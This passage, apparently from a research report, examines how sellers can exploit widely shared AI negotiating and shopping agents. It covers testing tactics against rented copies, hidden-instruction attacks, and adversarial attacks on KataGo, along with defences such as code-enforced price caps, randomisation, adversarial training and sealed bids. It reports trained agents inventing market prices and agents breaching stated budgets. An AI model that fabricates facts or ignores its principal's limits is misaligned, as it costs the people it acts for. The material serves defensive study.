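*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern of shared errors in a newer test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

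A firm that asks a second model to check its agent's deals could have the same problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when similar models share a flaw, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. If the seller's high opening price makes $95 look like a good result to the buyer's agent, a second model reading the same conversation may approve it for the same reason.

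Exam mistakes, however, are only indirect evidence about concessions. Some questions have one especially convincing wrong option, and people might choose it as often as models do. A negotiation has no such list of options, and two agents that both concede too much can do so at different times and for different reasons.

Kim and colleagues also measured how similar models' hiring decisions are. They simulated employers who each used one of 20 models to rank applicants and invited the top quarter to an interview. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% reflects both shared errors and shared good judgement.

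The same difficulty affects the evidence on shopping. Moore and Moore gave broad requests to four agents (Muse, Grok Bot, Instinct and Dots). When one agent picked a product, at least one of the other three also picked it 73% of the time, and all four had the same first choice in nearly a quarter of cases. If both figures describe the same picks, pairs of agents agreed between about 40% and 57% of the time. The agreement was clustered, because four agents that matched independently would hardly ever all agree.

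These agents may agree for good reasons. In one comparison, they chose a cheaper hairdryer 91% of the time after reading reviews suggesting it worked about as well as the expensive one. When two shops charged the same price, they chose the one with the better return policy in 86% of tests, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). They may also agree because they read so few product pages. When Muse searched with a browser, it read an average of three, and a seller missing from those pages has no chance of a sale.

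The overlap also depends on the request. When the user wanted a hairdryer for daily use, the agents chose the expensive one 88% of the time. For general graphic design software, they picked Canva in 78% of runs and never picked Adobe. When the user needed professional-level output, they always picked Adobe. A seller who tunes a listing for the broad request could lose the advantage once users specify what they need.

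To find shared weaknesses, an experimenter would have to look for bad choices that different agents share. One way is to offer every agent two products, one plainly worse, add the same misleading sentence to the worse product's description, and count how often different agents choose that product on the same request.

### Why sharing a model can also protect its users

When a developer repairs a shared model, that one repair can reach many users. Suppose buyers use a model in a million deals a year, and in 5% of them the seller has a practised tactic that costs the buyer $10.50. Together the buyers lose $525,000 a year, so spending $100,000 to find and remove the weakness would make sense for the developer. A single buyer with 500 deals loses only about $260 a year and would not pay for such a search.

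The results on hidden instructions suggest that developers can make a large difference to a model's resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. In their transfer test, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the test included attacks selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

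A developer has less reason to fix a bargaining weakness because its customers are the ones who lose money. A model that concedes less when it buys would also please buyers but not sellers, who may be customers too. Competition could still push developers to act if buyers choose models partly for how well they bargain. Not every fix reaches every user, because some firms stay on an older dated version and others run open-weight models on their own computers. An update can also introduce a new weakness to everyone who uses it at once.

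Seven computer security experts made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They warned that Microsoft's dominance put the security of computing at risk, since an attack on one system could reach most of the world's desktop computers. Their stated aim was to "break the monoculture" (quoted in Ward, 2003, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*).

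Bruce Schneier, another of the seven, later pointed out flaws in the argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) explains that running two systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. A second system also adds little variety. Potatoes in South America are resilient because farmers grow hundreds of varieties, and by that standard "two is little better than one". The same holds for the bargaining tactics in the table above.

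Birman and Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual warning about monocultures is too simple, and that it is sensible for everyone to run the same software if each copy automatically differs in ways that matter to an attacker. Microsoft had already moved in this direction in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code so that an attack built for one computer would be more likely to fail on the next (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Geer saw the change as "total vindication".

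This solution does not fully carry over to bargaining. Scrambling a program's layout does not change its normal behaviour, so honest users lose nothing. In a negotiation, the weakness is the behaviour itself, so an agent whose wording varies but whose average concessions stay the same is just as profitable for the seller. To reduce the seller's gain, principals would have to give their agents different bargaining strategies, and some of those would be worse than others.

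Sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), with a model of two firms that hire one after the other from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own staff, who are less accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next name on the same list, which has the same mistakes. If both use their staff, the second firm benefits from an independent ranking. In some cases, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if both relied on their staff.

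Something similar happens when buyers choose a model. With the earlier figures, searching for a weakness in a model that runs 9% of buyers' agents is unprofitable. If another 2% of buyers switch to that model, the search becomes profitable, and the original users start to lose money because of a choice that made sense for the newcomers.

More variety can mean less accuracy, though. When Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a job market, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies, which were less varied but more accurate than models chosen at random. A buyer faces a similar tradeoff. Suppose that, against ordinary sellers, the most popular model gets the buyer a price $5 better than an obscure one does, but that with the popular model the buyer pays $10.50 more to a seller who has practised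 against it than to an ordinary seller. The buyer is still better off with the popular model until almost half of the sellers have practised against it.

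## Defences and what they cost

A buyer can't stop suppliers from renting the model behind its agent, but it can make what they learn from the model less useful. The cheapest way to do this is to not let the model make decisions about price.

### Prices set by ordinary code

The software that runs an agent can check every number before it reaches the other side. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the model tries to accept $104, ordinary code blocks the acceptance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this hard enforcement. Under soft enforcement, the model is given its budget in its instructions and must keep to it on its own. The paper deals with budgets for computing, where the monitor can measure how much a reply used only after the model has finished it. A price cap is easier to enforce because the code can check the price before the deal is binding.

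Strong instructions don't replace such a check. Bergemann and colleagues told their agents never to accept a loss and to work through a calculation before each decision. The agents mostly obeyed, but a buyer running on o3 wore some sellers down. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to this buyer below cost in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. A check in code would have blocked all these sales. In a milder example from *TurnFlow* (2026), a user had at most $750 for a camera. A Google model recommended a Fujifilm and suggested buying it used, although the only Fujifilm price in the conversation was $899 and a $679 Canon fitted the budget.

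A price cap doesn't prevent losses inside the bargaining range, where most of the money is. An agent that always pays $99 never breaks a $100 cap. To prevent those losses, the code has to choose the offers as well as enforce the cap, leaving the model only to write the messages.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, split a negotiating program into one part that chose a move, such as proposing $50, and another that put it into words. They did this because networks trained to do both jobs at once were hard to control. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, used a fixed rule to set a buyer's offers and a language model to word them. The buyers' deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and their profits rose about tenfold. Many of these early models lost money when they set their own offers, so a current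 model would probably gain less.

When code instead of the model decides what to concede, a counterparty learns little by testing a rented copy of the model. The model can be left with little to do. In the opponent that Zhang and colleagues built for their haggling test, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), code sets the move and the price, and the model must repeat the exact price without adding any information. A counterparty facing such an agent has to learn the code's rule from real deals, where a failed experiment can lose the sale.

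However, the rule itself can reveal the limit. If the code opens at 60% of the limit, a supplier who has learned this can tell from a $60 opening offer that the limit is $100. The buyer can avoid this by basing its offers on market prices and using the limit only as a cap.

A rule also covers only the terms its author thought of. A supplier who can't raise the price may shorten the warranty or add a delivery fee. And the code will reject an offer to deliver a week sooner for $3 more than its price schedule allows, even if the buyer would have wanted that trade.

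Rigid offers can also lead to stalemate, which more code can help resolve. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a fixed recovery rule turned all five deadlocks into meetings at no extra model cost. The same experiments show why a second copy of the model is a poor substitute for code. The model's five replies met the requirements it was given but missed at least one that it wasn't, and a judge built from the same model approved four of them.

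### Private instructions

A counterparty's copy also lacks the principal's private instructions, so unusual instructions can spoil a practised tactic. Telling agents to push for the best result had little effect in Microsoft's test. Telling one to be stubborn has a large effect, as Liu and colleagues found with their seller, but an expensive one. Their deal rates and scores show roughly what the seller earned, here scaled to a $40 surplus:

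| Buyer | Seller's average gain, ordinary instructions | Seller's average gain, told to be stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against this seller | $6 | $11 |
| GPT-5.4, not trained for the task | $21 | under $3 |

A seller instructed to be stubborn earns almost twice as much from the trained buyer, but loses nearly all its sales with the ordinary one. The instruction raises the seller's total earnings only if more than about three quarters of buyers have practised against the seller. A milder instruction might do better, and the principal can search for one by running negotiations on the shared model, as a counterparty would.

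### What random concessions hide

A principal could also make its agent's concessions random. Suppose the buyer's code picks a ceiling of $70, $80 or $90 with equal probability at the start of each negotiation, and the seller, whose cost is $60, makes one final quote. If the seller could foresee the ceiling, it would quote exactly that amount and earn $20 on average. A seller who knows only the odds does best by quoting $80, which the agent accepts two times in three, for an average profit of $13.33. Hiding the ceiling therefore costs the seller $6.67 per negotiation on average.

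The buyer does not receive this money. It gains $20 in two negotiations out of three and nothing in the third, which also averages $13.33. If the seller were convinced that the ceiling was always $70, the buyer would gain $30 every time. The economists John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1983 that a seller who can hold firm does best with a single take-it-or-leave-it price, and the same reasoning applies to a buyer. A seller can still learn the odds when ceilings are random, and it needs only those to choose its quote.

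The code also has to keep the same randomly drawn ceiling for the whole negotiation. If it draws a new one every turn, a seller who repeats a price of $90 for five turns will succeed 87% of the time.

Randomising is more useful for deciding when to check a price. Suppose an item costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. The seller can quote $80 or $95, and the agent accepts either unless it spends $2 to ask a rival, who charges $80. A seller who quotes $95 loses the sale if the agent asks. If the agent asks at random in 45% of negotiations, quoting $95 earns the seller an average of 0.55 × $35, or $19.25, while quoting $80 earns a certain $20. The seller therefore quotes $80, and the buyer gains an average of $19.10 after paying for the checks. The buyer would gain $18 by always asking and $5 by never asking. If the agent asked in every second negotiation, a seller who knew the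 pattern would quote $95 in the others, and the buyer's average gain would fall to $11.50. Random checks still work when the seller knows the odds, because the risk of losing the sale deters it from quoting $95.

A language model should not make the random choice itself. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 picked 42 in 78% of calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

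*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When told to choose between options with stated, unequal probabilities, the models almost always chose the more likely option after reasoning about it. A model told to ask a rival 45% of the time might therefore almost never ask, which would leave the buyer in the example with $5. When the models were told to choose options equally often and could see their previous choices, five of the six switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who knew the last choice could usually predict the next.

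Giving the models a random-number tool largely solved this problem. The average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about as low as chance allows in samples of that size. But the tool was not enough when the models had to choose the probabilities themselves.

Foster used a version of matching pennies that pays one player a bonus for winning with one particular option. In equilibrium, that player should still choose the option half the time, because choosing it more often would make the player predictable. Without the tool, all six models chose it at least 95% of the time when the bonus was largest. An opponent who knew this could earn about 30% more than in equilibrium. With the tool available, an opponent could still exploit four of the six models, earning about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. One of the four, Gemma 4, used the tool in only 7% of decisions in the games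 with larger bonuses.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that extra training made models sample more accurately, even from kinds of distributions they had not practised. Letting code make the random choice is simpler. *FishBargain* (2025), a system for sellers on the Chinese second-hand site Xianyu, draws each counter-offer at random between two bounds, and a language model writes the accompanying message.

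### Training an agent to hold out

Principals who want the model to keep bargaining freely can train a model of their own. SocialRL, the method that Hua and colleagues published in August 2026, rewards a small model for the value of its final deal. Its effect on haggling is clearest in the task based on Craigslist listings, where the buyer has a private target price. Before training, 3% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target. After training, 78% were. Applied to an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, its average offers would be:

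| Buyer | Opening | Second offer | Third offer | Fourth offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| Trained | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

In one negotiation over an item with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and bought at $190. The untrained buyer also mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages. That share fell to 1.0% after the first stage of training, in which the model imitated recorded negotiations.

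Training of this kind removes weaknesses that a counterparty would otherwise exploit. If the principal also keeps the new model private, nobody can rent a copy to practise against. However, GPT-5.5, a public model, scored higher than the trained models on five of the six tasks, so a principal may have to choose between a stronger negotiator and a private one.

Training also had drawbacks. After the imitation stage, the share of the buyer's messages that referred to market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The buyer had no information about comparable prices, so it had made some of them up. In a meeting-scheduling task, the trained agent got better times for its user but arranged a meeting in only 74% of cases, compared with 92% for an agent without that training. Training on meetings also cut the model's Craigslist score by almost half.

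The new behaviour may also create a new weakness. If the trained buyer's opening offer in the shopping task always stays close to its average of 36% of the limit, a seller can estimate the limit by dividing the offer by 0.36. Hua and colleagues report only the average, not how much the offers vary, and they did not train an opponent to beat the new agent.

### Training against exploiters

Another approach makes resistance to exploitation part of the training. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train a model to maximise

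J = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx

where u is the agent's own payoff, e is how much extra a set of aggressive opponents earns against it, c measures collusion, and x measures harm to others. The λ terms set the weight of each penalty.

Their results also show that ordinary training can make an agent easier to exploit. They first trained two small models to imitate recorded play. In a negotiation over several items, this raised one model's exploitability from 0.06 to 6.03 on the paper's scale, because the model learned to concede on every item. Training with the penalties then lowered its exploitability to 0.14 and raised its payoff to 81% above the original model's. The other model's exploitability, measured in a simpler negotiation, rose from 1.50 to 2.00 after imitation and fell to zero after training with the penalties.

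A score of zero means only that the opponents in the set gained nothing extra, and a counterparty may try a different strategy. The protection can also disappear with more training. In a small poker game, one model's exploitability fell from 0.705 to zero partway through training and then rose to 0.847, so a firm that kept the final version would have had a more exploitable agent than the one it started with.

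Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains strategies against a growing set of opponents. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. A program keeps a collection of buyer and seller strategies, plays every buyer against every seller, and uses the payoffs to decide how much weight each strategy should have. It then trains a new seller to do as well as possible against the weighted mix of buyers, trains a new buyer in the same way against the sellers, adds both to the collection and repeats. In the $100/$60 example, a seller trained against the halfway rule would learn to open at $150. The next buyer would learn to ignore extreme openings, and the next seller would have to find another tactic.

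The weights keep the new strategies from becoming too narrow. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write each new strategy as a computer program. Its best version had an exploitability of 25.2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors, compared with 67.2 for a mid-sized language model playing directly, though with a wide margin of error. The paper suggests that a model shown only one opponent may write a program that beats that opponent but loses to others. Showing it five encourages more general play.

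Repeated training reduces an exploiter's winnings. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that improved by playing against itself. The researchers trained separate opponents to exploit it at different stages. These opponents won about 1.0 units a round against an early version and 0.25 against later ones, so the later versions were still beatable.

Bargaining has no single equilibrium to train towards, so the trainer also has to decide what share of the surplus the agent should insist on. An agent that insists on too much will lose deals.

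### What happened when Go programmers made repairs

The longest record of such repairs comes from Go. After attackers beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, its developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions that showed the trick. The repaired program learned to beat the original attacker. Later versions of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describe this repair and report that, after the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo.

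Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo. The December 2023 version had trained on the ring positions for more than twice as long, but a new variant of the attack still won 65% of games against it. A different attacker used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give up two stones, and won 91% of games at a lower search setting. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions before each move.

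The researchers also tried two defences of their own. In the first, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker beat it in 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computation. The new attacker won less often when the defender searched further ahead. In the second, they used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but the resulting program was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

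*Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in other areas of machine learning, where a defence usually counters one attack and researchers then find another. A firm that repairs its negotiating agent should therefore test it against a newly trained opponent as well as the tactic that prompted the repair.

The attackers in Go could play against each repaired program as often as they liked. Counterparties can do the same with a repaired public model by renting it, but not with an agent that a firm has changed in private. A partial repair is also worth more in bargaining than in Go. If it cuts the gain from the best tactic from $6.50 to $2 a deal, a $13,000 search pays off only if at least about a third of buyers use the model, up from 10%.

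### Several models, and hiding which one is in use

A buyer can also switch between models so that a tactic found on one works less often. The cost depends on how good the alternatives are. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, the best buyer got 46.3% of the available surplus, counting failed talks as zero, and the worst got 21.0%. The models are old, but the arithmetic would be similar for new ones:

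| Models the buyer uses equally | Buyer's average gain from a $40 surplus | Cost per deal of switching |
|---|---|---|
| o3 only | $18.52 | none |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | $17.94 | $0.58 |
| All five models in the tournament | $14.07 | $4.45 |

Suppose a seller who has practised against o3 costs a buyer using o3 $10.50 per deal, and the tactic works only on o3. Switching between two models saves the buyer an average of $5.25 per deal with such a seller, which is worth the cost of switching if more than 11% of sellers have practised. Switching among all five saves $8.40 but is worth the cost only if more than 53% have. If the tactic works on every model, switching saves nothing.

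Switching between models also fails if the seller can tell which one it is facing. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors loses to an opponent who can simulate the chosen robot. A single robot that picks its move at random stays unpredictable.

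They also note that a player may hide its agent's design to make simulation harder. The methods that identify models use wording, clicks or answers to questions, so an agent that sends only prices in a fixed format should reveal much less. Concealment also has drawbacks. Some shops admit only agents that identify themselves, and a price ceiling can't deter high quotes if sellers don't know about it.

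### Limits on bulk testing

A developer could limit how many similar negotiations one customer runs. Choosing between three quotes with the method described earlier takes 2,400 runs. With a limit of 500 a day, a seller would need five days, or one day with five accounts. The limit would slow a search through 30,000 tactics or a training run of 30,720 negotiations much more. It would have no effect on open-weight models that sellers run themselves.

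Honest testing looks much the same to the developer as testing meant to exploit an agent. A company checking whether its own agent overpays has to run the same simulated haggling as a supplier trying to make it overpay. Researchers need large samples too. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations, and Foster collected more than 6,000 decisions from each commercial model.

A strict limit could hurt honest testers more than exploiters. An auditor needs many observations to detect a small bias, and Foster used 1,440 to have an 88% chance of noticing a five-point departure from an even split. Very few are enough for an exploiter when the bias is large. If a model picks the same option nine times in its first ten decisions, the opponent already has good evidence of a bias, because a model that chose evenly would pick that option at least nine times only about 1% of the time.

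Developers could instead give higher limits to customers who register their tests and agree to report the weaknesses they find. This would preserve most research but let developers influence who may study their products. A supplier could also register, since it has a legitimate reason to test its own sales agent.

### Rival quotes and sealed offers

Competition between sellers makes the agent's bargaining habits matter less. Suppose each seller submits one sealed quote, and the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest quote. A seller can't raise the price it receives by quoting above its cost, but it can lose a profitable sale. The buyer doesn't have to bargain, and ordinary code can pick the winner.

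If sellers' costs are spread evenly between $60 and $100, and the buyer will pay up to $100, the average price depends on how many take part:

| Number of sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| 2 | $86.67 |
| 3 | $80.00 |
| 5 | $73.33 |
| 9 | $68.00 |

With three sellers, the buyer does as well on average as it would by splitting the surplus evenly with a $60 seller, and a supplier gains nothing by studying the buyer's model. But collecting quotes takes time, and some products have only one supplier. The agent has to wait for every quote, and code should enforce this because models often take the first proposal they receive. Sellers may also collude to keep their quotes high.

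When there is only one seller, both sides can submit a single sealed price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Neither side can then anchor the other with an opening offer or leak its limit in conversation. But the buyer still has a reason to write less than its limit, and the seller more than its cost. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. If the buyer's limit and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with a $100 limit writes $75 and a seller with a $60 cost writes $65, so they trade at $70. In this equilibrium, the two sides never trade when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's cost by less than $25, and about 16% of the possible gains from trade are lost.

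Better rules can't fully solve this. As Bergemann and colleagues note, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side knows only its own limit, and a gain from trade is possible but not certain, no voluntary trading system can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Sealed offers also don't protect a principal that lets the shared model choose the amount. If the model tends to offer close to its limit, a supplier can discover this by testing a rented copy and then submit a high price. When Arumugam and colleagues trained agents for repeated sealed-bid auctions, aggressive bidders still gained something against both final agents.

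### When both sides practise

Large firms may end up practising against each other. Suppose a supplier and a retailer make 5,000 deals with each other a year. If only the supplier practises, it spends $13,000 on the search and gains $6.50 per deal, or $32,500 over the year, while the retailer loses $10.50 per deal, or $52,500. This gives the retailer reason to practise as well. If the two efforts cancel out, each firm has spent $13,000 for no gain, and both would be better off with sealed offers or an agreed price formula.

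They may not cancel out. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game and look for its equilibria, which need not split the surplus evenly. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 was the strongest model on average in both roles, but when it played both sides, the seller got 67.7% of the surplus. The seller always named the first price, which probably helped. A retailer might therefore gain more from changing who makes the first offer than from another round of practice.

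Agents could also simulate each other during the talks, and then each simulation would have to include the other side's simulation. In the study of opponent simulation described earlier, one level took about 11 times as many tokens as an ordinary negotiation. A second level at the same rate would take about 121 times as many, so the cost of tokens limits the depth of simulation, and the side with more money can simulate more levels.

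Small firms can afford some of the defences. A price cap takes a few lines of code, and asking for a second quote takes little more. The training by Arumugam and colleagues needed one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 12 hours, although a firm would also need someone who can do the training and check the result. Repeatedly searching for new weaknesses is too expensive for most small firms, because a firm making 500 purchases a year, half of them from practised suppliers, loses only about $2,600.

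Such a firm could buy protection from a vendor that spreads the cost over many clients. But if all those clients use the same protected agent, and suppliers can also open accounts with the vendor, the agent becomes another shared target. The vendor can reduce this risk by giving each client its own offer rules and keeping those rules out of trial accounts. People who use a shopping assistant for twenty purchases a year have the least reason to pay for protection, because they would lose only about $210 even if every seller had practised. They depend on the price caps and comparison quotes that the assistant's developer includes by default.

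## The law on exploiting a predictable automated counterparty

A buyer who learns that a supplier practised against the model used by the buyer's AI agent may want to cancel the resulting deals or recover some of the money. No court seems to have ruled on a bargaining tactic developed on a rented language model. The closest decisions concern trading programs that followed fixed rules, so applying them to purchasing agents is partly inference.

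### Hard bargaining and deception

English law lets each side in a negotiation pursue its own interests. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith because it conflicted with that freedom. French law does require good faith in negotiations, but a seller still need not tell the buyer what the item is worth.

A false statement of fact can be fraud. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a broker had sold shares by inventing two rival bidders, and the House of Lords awarded the buyer damages. A bluff about one's own limit is harder to classify. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers treat a statement such as "I won't go below $90" as a normal part of negotiating, not as a claim of fact like "Another buyer has offered me $95."

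Lying to a machine can also be a crime. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications, even if no human reads it.

The table applies English law to a sale between two businesses:

| Seller's conduct | Likely legal position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opens at $150 for an item that costs $60 | Lawful | Settled |
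| Keeps its own reservation price secret | Lawful | Settled |
| Practises in private on a rented copy | Lawful | Inference |
| Invents a rival bid | The buyer can usually cancel or claim damages, and it may be fraud | Settled for human buyers, probable for agents |
| Hides instructions to the buyer's agent in a message | May be fraud or computer misuse | Untested |

Practising privately against the same public model is probably lawful because the seller doesn't communicate with the buyer or access the buyer's computers. An opening price of $150 isn't a lie just because the seller used the results to choose it. But a seller who stole the real instructions of the buyer's agent to improve its practice copy could be liable for misusing confidential information.

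### Two Norwegian traders and a broker's program

In 2007, two day traders in Norway, working independently, noticed a flaw in a program run by the broker Timber Hill. The program offered to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. Whenever a trader bought shares, however few, it raised both prices.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, trades up to 1,000 shares at a time, and moves both prices by one krone after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then 10 shares each at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The program now pays 104. The trader sells it 1,000 shares at 104 and the other 40 at 103, for a profit of 2,980 kroner.

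The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), covers 72 such episodes, most of which lasted only a few minutes. One trader made 243,000 kroner before fees and the other 156,442. In 2010, a district court convicted both of market manipulation, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated most of the money. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

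All five judges agreed that the trades met the statute's definition of market manipulation. The small purchases suggested demand that did not exist, and the resulting prices were artificial. But the majority applied an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that the legislature did not mean to punish, even though the statute's wording covers it.

The majority reasoned that market professionals generally accepted this kind of trading, and that the traders acted openly, gave no false information, and were too small to do the market much harm. In its view, they had also helped to remove an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. It added that a firm may sensibly choose a simple program and accept some losses to people who work out its pattern, and was reluctant to criminalize other investors for adapting to such a program. Justice Webster,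 who wrote the leading opinion, reached this result with some doubt.

The dissenting judges objected that the traders had created artificial prices purely to profit from them. They also rejected the comparison with beating a weak human trader. A person would soon notice the losses and change, while the program repeated its mistake for months because the people responsible for it had not noticed. A purchasing agent that starts every deal with no memory of earlier ones would also keep repeating a mistake until the people responsible for it noticed.

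The decision leaves much unsettled even in share trading. In *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), asked afterwards whether people were free to manipulate the market when the other side is a robot, and pointed to the majority's doubts and a forthcoming EU regulation. That regulation now applies in Norway. Its list of manipulative conduct, quoted in a decision by the country's financial regulator (Finanstilsynet, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*), includes certain orders that make it harder for others to identify genuine ones. A court applying the newer rules might not acquit.

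Market-manipulation law protects the public prices of securities, so it would not normally apply to a supplier who sells lamps to one retailer. The Norwegian case is still a useful analogy. If judges hesitated to punish people for exploiting a program in a closely regulated market, a criminal court is unlikely to punish a supplier merely for learning how an agent concedes. The analogy doesn't cover a supplier who also invents a rival bid, because the Norwegian traders made no false statements.

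### Trades at 250 times the market price

The second case, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), concerns whether the losing side can cancel the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program did about 98% of the market-making. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update this program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

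The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's software always needed a starting price, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the market was empty. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when that ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

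Quoine's terms said that a filled order was irreversible, so Quoine relied on the law of mistake to argue that the trades were invalid. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

No person on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the court assessed the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

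The court found that he did not. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. The court also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract by four votes to one.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. Any human trader who saw them would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown.

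A seller who practises against a copy of the buyer's agent knows much more than Boonen did, but that knowledge matters only if the agent misunderstands a term of the contract, such as the price. Suppose the agent pays $95 after the seller opens at $150. The agent has understood the price and made a poor bargain, which the law of mistake does not undo. Now suppose the seller's tests show that the agent often reads a price per item as the price for a pair, and the seller words its offer to cause that error. The buyer is then mistaken about the price, and the test records would be strong evidence that the seller knew of the mistake. Both conclusions are inferences from *Quoine*, but the first also follows from long-settled contract law.

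The seller's knowledge may also matter when the seller has persuaded the agent to reveal its limit. A seller who knows that a human agent is exceeding their authority normally can't hold the principal to the deal. If courts apply the same rule to software, a seller who learns that the limit is $100 and then gets the agent to agree to $104 could not enforce the sale. A seller who never learned the limit would be in a stronger position.

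*Quoine* is a less certain guide when the seller's tactics come from a language model. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and the court limited its test to such programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". If a salesperson reads the test results and chooses a tactic, a court would probably start with what the salesperson knew. The law is unsettled for cases where the seller's software finds a tactic among thousands and uses it without anyone reading it.

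The Singapore Court of Appeal also noted that the traders had not bargained for a right to review trades after their programs made them. A buyer could protect itself by writing such a right into its purchasing terms, for example by allowing itself a day to cancel any order its agent places. The right must be part of the contract. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this gave it no right to do so.

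### When a seller misleads a consumer's agent

Consumers have more protection than businesses. UK and EU law forbid traders from misleading consumers or putting undue pressure on them in ways likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. These rules mostly don't protect businesses, so a factory whose purchasing agent overpays has to rely on contract and fraud law.

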